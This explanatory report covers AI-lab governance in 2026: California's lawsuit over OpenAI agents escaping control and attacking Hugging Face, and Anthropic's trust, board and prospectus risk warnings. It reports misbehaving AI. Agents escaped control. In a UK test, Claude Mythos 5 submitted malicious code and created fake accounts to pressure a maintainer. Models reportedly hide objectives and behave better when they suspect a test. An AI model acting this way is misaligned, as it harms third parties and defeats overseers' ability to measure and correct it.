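In November OpenAI said that employees can flag safety incidents for possible public disclosure. If people disagree about whether to disclose one, the Safety Advisory Group decides. The group consists of OpenAI's own safety leaders and makes recommendations to its executives. Sending these disputes to the Safety and Security Committee instead would have let directors regularly see which incidents staff considered serious.

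### California's lawsuit

California sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company on November 16. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped, broke its own internal policies, and misled the public about how carefully it ran its tests. The state calls the attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety.

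The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigation by refusing to give details of every incident it knew about. According to Xinhua, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. Many of the undisclosed incidents could have been minor, but only OpenAI can show that, and the state says it has received little beyond public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

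OpenAI replied that California seemed to be singling it out for a problem that all the big AI labs have found, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). Other labs' models do misbehave in tests, so it is fair to object to treating OpenAI as uniquely reckless. But that objection doesn't answer the charge that the company saw these particular signs and carried on. If every major lab had found the problem, OpenAI had more reason to take the signs seriously.

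One of the state's claims seems overstated. The state says in its complaint that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. But according to OpenAI's published timeline, its own monitoring raised the alarm on July 19, six days after the break-in ended, and OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day. Hugging Face then helped confirm that the two companies were investigating the same attack.

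The complaint also quotes current and former OpenAI employees as warning of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". That warning appears word for word in Christiano's statement about joining the foundation's board. The state is using a director's public warning as evidence against the organisation he helps to oversee. Other directors may therefore keep their own estimates private, much as security chiefs worried about writing down weaknesses after the SEC sued SolarWinds.

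The state is asking for a court order to change how OpenAI tests its models, which would probably matter more to the company than the financial penalties. The state also wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for every violation of its unfair competition law. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total up to $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted a separate violation for every customer who saw a misleading statement.

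Unlike the shareholders who sued Boeing and SolarWinds, California doesn't have to show that directors acted in bad faith, because it is suing the organisations under consumer protection and public nuisance law. If the case reaches discovery, the state could ask for the Safety and Security Committee's minutes and find out when its members first heard about the message board.

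## Anthropic's trust, board and share prospectus

In October 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude AI models, warned prospective investors in its share prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Directors sign such filings, so no one on the board can plausibly claim to be unaware of the warning. If the board still gives the danger too little weight, the cause is probably money, competition or a lack of power to act.

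Seven people who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic, and all seven still help run it. Before its shares began trading on November 19, they had to disclose how they had divided control.

### Who elects the directors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the share sale, describes five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
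| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, with at most 49.9% of the votes between them |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |
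| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, none with a financial stake in Anthropic, and it picks four of the company's seven directors. Holders of Class F and Class A shares elect the other three, but the founders control the result because they have 50.1 percent of those votes. The founders decide by majority how to cast their votes. If they can't reach a majority, their votes are divided in the same proportions as the public's, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The founders lose this 50.1 percent once the arrangement has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

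In 2023 Anthropic explained why it wanted a trust. Its status as a public benefit corporation lets directors consider the public's interests, but only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors, so all the pressure on them comes from investors. The trust was meant to be a shareholder that would hold directors to the company's mission. Anthropic expected it to stay out of daily business and focus on extreme events. For example, it could make sure the company's leaders had reason to check future models for catastrophic risks when they might prefer to be first to market.

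Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The four in office when the company filed its prospectus were:

- Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, who led the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist who also advises the US government on defence technology.

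None of them is an AI safety researcher. The trust used to include one, Paul Christiano, but he left in April 2024 to work for the US government (*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*). He is now a director of OpenAI's foundation. The fifth seat became vacant in August 2026, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, became an Anthropic executive (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). A trustee who might later want a job at Anthropic has a reason to get along with management, even without owning any shares, though one such move doesn't show that trustees are seeking jobs.

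The trust also lost its majority on the board when Jay Kreps, one of its four directors, resigned in May. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found the seat still empty in early October. The board then had three directors chosen by the trust (Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan) and three chosen by shareholders (Dario Amodei, the chief executive, his sister Daniela Amodei, who chairs the board, and Yasmin Razavi). Under the charter at the time, the chief executive broke ties, so the shareholders' directors would have won if the two groups had disagreed about a dangerous model. The trustees could have restored the trust's majority at any point by filling the seat.

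### How the trust could be overruled

Suppose the trustees think a new model is too dangerous to release and the founders want to go ahead. The trustees can't order a delay themselves, but they can press their four directors to vote for one and replace any who refuse. Four of the seven votes would be enough to stop the release or to dismiss Amodei as chief executive, although the founders could keep him on the board.

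It is harder to establish what the founders could do next. In 2023 Anthropic said it had included "failsafe" provisions that let large enough majorities of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majorities would rise as the trust gained power. Anthropic said it included the provisions because the design was an experiment and might need fixing. That is a sensible reason, but the provisions could also help anyone who wanted to remove a trust that was doing its job.

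loops looked for this provision in the charter Anthropic adopted in September 2026 and couldn't find it. The charter allowed the trust's share to become an ordinary one only if the trust agreed. loops concluded that the override must be in the trust's own founding agreement, which wasn't public, and noted that a second unpublished agreement might restrict which directors the trust can choose. After the prospectus came out, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

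If he is right, employees hold the deciding votes in the most serious kind of dispute. Many joined Anthropic because they worry about AI, so they might side with the trustees. But when OpenAI's staff forced Altman's return, many of them were about to sell shares, and Anthropic's staff would see every day in the share price what a delay was costing.

Accounts also differ on whether the trust can veto anything. A *Wall Street Journal* article, translated in Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), says the trust can block important decisions, under terms Anthropic hadn't disclosed. Anthropic's 2023 description gives it only a right to advance notice of certain actions. According to loops, these include transferring a sufficiently capable model to somebody else. Both accounts could be accurate if the trust blocks decisions through its directors, but that takes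 longer than a veto, and the delay matters because a model release can't be undone.

### Where a safety warning would go

Anthropic calls its safety framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. As the policy stood before a rewrite in February 2026, a warning about a new model went through three steps:

1. Staff tested the model and wrote reports on what it could do and whether the safeguards were good enough.
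2. The chief executive and another executive, the responsible scaling officer, decided whether to go ahead.
3. The board and the trust received the decision and the reports before the release.

This is better than what Boeing's directors had in 2018, because the reports had to reach people outside management while there was still time to object. But management wrote the reports and had already made up its mind. Directors who received a long technical report along with management's decision to proceed, perhaps days before a launch, would have needed to find a flaw that the company's own specialists had missed or played down.

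OpenAI's arrangement has the same weakness, but its safety committee has written authority to halt a release. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen an explicit mandate in Anthropic's prospectus to defer to the board on such decisions. Anthropic's board can overrule its chief executive without one, but a power is easier to use when it is assigned in writing. Otherwise, each director may assume that the decision belongs to management.

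Anthropic's board now has a safety and risk committee. Stelling and colleagues had marked the company's framework down for not designating one. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, lists its members as Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Liddell, a former White House official. A drug company's chief executive should be used to products that pass their tests and still hurt people, and that experience may be as useful here as knowing how a language model works. To judge how much the committee can do, we would need to know what it must receive and whether a release has to wait for it.

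California's SB 53 requires quarterly reports that give staff a way to reach the directors without depending on the chief executive's judgment. But the law doesn't guarantee that the trustees, who choose most of the directors, will hear what the directors were told.

The board had to approve any changes to the framework, after consulting the trust. In February 2026 Anthropic used this process to drop its best-known commitment, a promise to pause development if its models became more capable than it could safely control. Its argument for flexibility has some merit, since a company that pauses alone may fall behind less careful rivals. But a limit that the board can remove once it starts to constrain the company gives directors little help in resisting commercial pressure. The trustees don't seem to have published their advice.

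### What investors read about extinction

The prospectus runs to roughly 300 pages, and about 94 of them describe risks, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Most of that space goes to the kinds of trouble any large technology company might have, along with some peculiar to Anthropic, such as its legal fight with the Pentagon. The passages on dangerous AI are short by comparison, but several are specific:

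- Advanced systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention".
- Claude writes a growing share of Anthropic's code and does some of its safety research, so a misaligned model (one whose behaviour departs from what its developers intend) could undermine that research or affect the training of later models.
- Models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, so the company's ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".
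- The whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

The third item should worry a director most. Investigators later found that the system sending reports to Boeing's safety committee was inadequate, but nobody had warned the directors. Anthropic has warned its directors and the public that reassuring test results may become less informative. A board that took this warning seriously would ask for evidence that doesn't rely on the model's cooperation, and would become more cautious about releases as its measurements became less reliable.

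On November 2 the company also warned that internal estimates suggested it "may imminently meet" its own policy's definition of dramatically faster progress caused by AI, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Meeting that definition would trigger extra safety rules. This is close to the kind of warning that directors at other companies never received, since the company set a threshold in advance and said it was near it.

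It may still carry little legal weight, because it signals neither lawbreaking nor a particular harm. A Delaware judge who followed the reasoning in the second Boeing case would probably not call it a red flag. That could change if Anthropic crossed the threshold and then skipped the extra rules, because SB 53 requires the company to follow its published framework.

### Frank or played down?

Mowshowitz mainly complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats most alignment problems as ordinary engineering problems. He thinks the company wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business, and so understated both the danger and what it would give up for safety.

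What Anthropic's people say elsewhere supports him. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. A statement that AI "could" pose an existential risk is true whether the chance is 25 percent or one in a million, but an investor or a director would act very differently on those two numbers.

Even so, the warning is unusually frank for a securities filing. Nolan calls the risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company trying to go public. Anthropic also admits that the concern exists "within our organization", which a cautious lawyer might have cut. The warning could have put off investors, to whom the company was trying to sell tens of billions of dollars of shares.

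The State of AI, a news site, argued before the filing that Anthropic had lost little by discussing existential risk, because doing so made it look more responsible than its rivals. Investors can sue over a false or misleading securities filing, so the prospectus is better evidence of what the company will stand behind than a blog post or a podcast. But, as with cyber risk, the threat of lawsuits also encourages companies to list every danger, so the general statement about risks to humanity could be sincere, legal protection, or both. The sentences on hidden objectives and worsening measurements are more convincing, because they wouldn't appear in a standard list of risks.

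Neither side of this argument bears directly on whether the board underreacts. Anthropic's stated plans matter more for that question than how alarming it sounds. On Mowshowitz's reading, the company will let outside evaluators work inside it but won't slow down alone, because it thinks a slowdown only works across the industry. He also finds that its central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. So Anthropic says its survival depends on AI improving AI, which would also trigger its extra safety rules.

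This can be a consistent position. If several companies are about to reach the same point, one company's pause might delay the danger by only a few months and leave the least careful company in the lead. But the position depends on an estimate of what rivals would do, and every company has a financial interest in concluding that its rivals wouldn't stop either. An independent board could demand evidence for that estimate, or ask what Anthropic would do if a rival offered to slow down too.

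Anthropic has also made it expensive to keep a model off the market. Rijo reports that the company's purchase commitments and leases total about $895 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all for computing. Spread evenly, that is about $45 billion a year, most of it presumably due whether or not a model is on sale. Revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, and Anthropic still made an operating loss.

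There is some evidence that Anthropic does give up revenue for safety. It limited access to Mythos Preview, a model that was especially good at hacking. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report, also quotes the company as saying it chose not to build image and video generators, to save computing power for its "research and safety priorities". Limiting Mythos Preview is the better example, because selling it more widely would have brought in money immediately. Skipping image generators may also have been good business for a company that earns most of its money from other things.

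### Warnings from staff and from a test

In September 2026, before the prospectus was public, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. He said neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) quotes the warning that AI labs are "gambling with our lives".

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then publicly agreed with him. According to The State of AI, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the decade above 10 percent and wrote that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He considered current models low-risk, according to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety.

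This is nearly the opposite of organisational silence. A senior employee contradicted the reassuring version in public and kept his job. The directors could also read the warning in the news, as Boeing's could after the Lion Air crash. But openness can make a warning easier to discount. If everybody at a company says that its work might end the world and they all keep doing it, a new director may conclude that the statement isn't meant to change anything.

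The warnings were also about future systems, and directors would have had trouble basing a decision on them. A 10 percent chance over ten years is about 1 percent a year if the risk is spread evenly. Hubinger evidently doesn't think the risk is even, since he considers today's models low-risk. A board that agreed with him completely could reasonably release the current model, but it should be able to say what result would make it hold back a later one.

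In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, Anthropic's current model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. The model had internet access and its safeguards against hacking were turned off, so ordinary customers were not using the same system. Anthropic still called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

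The institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. That didn't lower the rate of attacks, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often and said more often that they were being tested. The lower rate could be real progress, but some of it may come from models behaving well when they suspect a test, which is the measurement problem Anthropic described in its prospectus. A summary for directors might still present the lower rate as progress.

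Anthropic published its assessment of the incident in October. Its *Alignment* page also lists an October 9 report on unintended actions by Claude during tests and inside the company. Both came out less than three weeks before the prospectus, which suggests that managers weren't trying to hide bad news ahead of the share sale.

Much less is public about what the board and the trust did. No vote, meeting or order by either in response to Coxon, Hubinger or the British test seems to have been reported. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary of about two pages from the trust, so the trustees can address the public there. But a yearly commentary can't show when they learned of a particular problem or whether they asked for anything to change.

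On November 9, a week after Anthropic told investors that it might be about to cross its own threshold, it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which it described as its most capable models for demanding technical work. Anthropic's *Announcements* page shows that it began presenting the share offering to investors the next day. This release is a good test of the whole arrangement, although the timing doesn't prove that the offering hurried it, and the models may have passed every check. Useful details would include whether the safety and risk committee saw the test results before the release, how long it had to read them and whether it asked for anything. The committee could provide most of this in a date and one sentence, without revealing any secrets.

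### What public shareholders could change

Public investors can't take control through votes. Anthropic tells them that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote or an election. In June, before the founders' special share was public, Gioino's *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (2026) reported a concern from Harvard Law School about investors' power over the mission. The founders' 50.1 percent largely removes the danger that outside shareholders will vote the mission away, at least while enough founders stay, but it also makes the mission depend more on the founders.

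Lichtenberg reports that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the $83 offering price. If a delay cut the share price by 10 percent, each founder's holding would lose about $2 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, so the personal loss would be nearer $400 million, but founders who expect to do good with the shares they give away might mind losing that money too.

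Frazier called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped choose the first trustees, which he said could help preserve the mission or make the trustees less independent. Because the trust controls most of the board seats, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and doesn't need a nominating committee made up of independent directors. It has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee.

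*Developments — Artificial Intelligence (2025)*, in the *Harvard Law Review*, attributes Altman's return to OpenAI to pressure from Microsoft, which was both an investor and a supplier, and from a workforce that OpenAI couldn't replace. No share class can block this kind of pressure. Anthropic's situation is similar. Google has almost no votes at Anthropic, but Anthropic has committed to spend about $121 billion on Google's cloud services. Employees of a listed company can also sell their shares more easily, so a fall in the share price hurts them immediately.

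*Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026) is a discussion with Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School about what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts badly with profit. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), the outside lawyers who designed Anthropic's trust, gave their answer in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which presents the trust as a way of adjusting corporate governance so that AI develops safely. They wrote before the trust had faced a serious conflict.

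Going public makes it much easier for shareholders to sue over how the board balances profit and public benefit. Before the listing, a suit required a 2 percent stake, worth about $19 billion at Anthropic's May valuation of $965 billion. Now $2 million of stock is enough, or about 24,000 shares at the offering price. A group of investors worried about safety, or even one rich investor, could bring such a case and ask for the board's records. So could an investor who thinks the directors care too much about safety and too little about returns.
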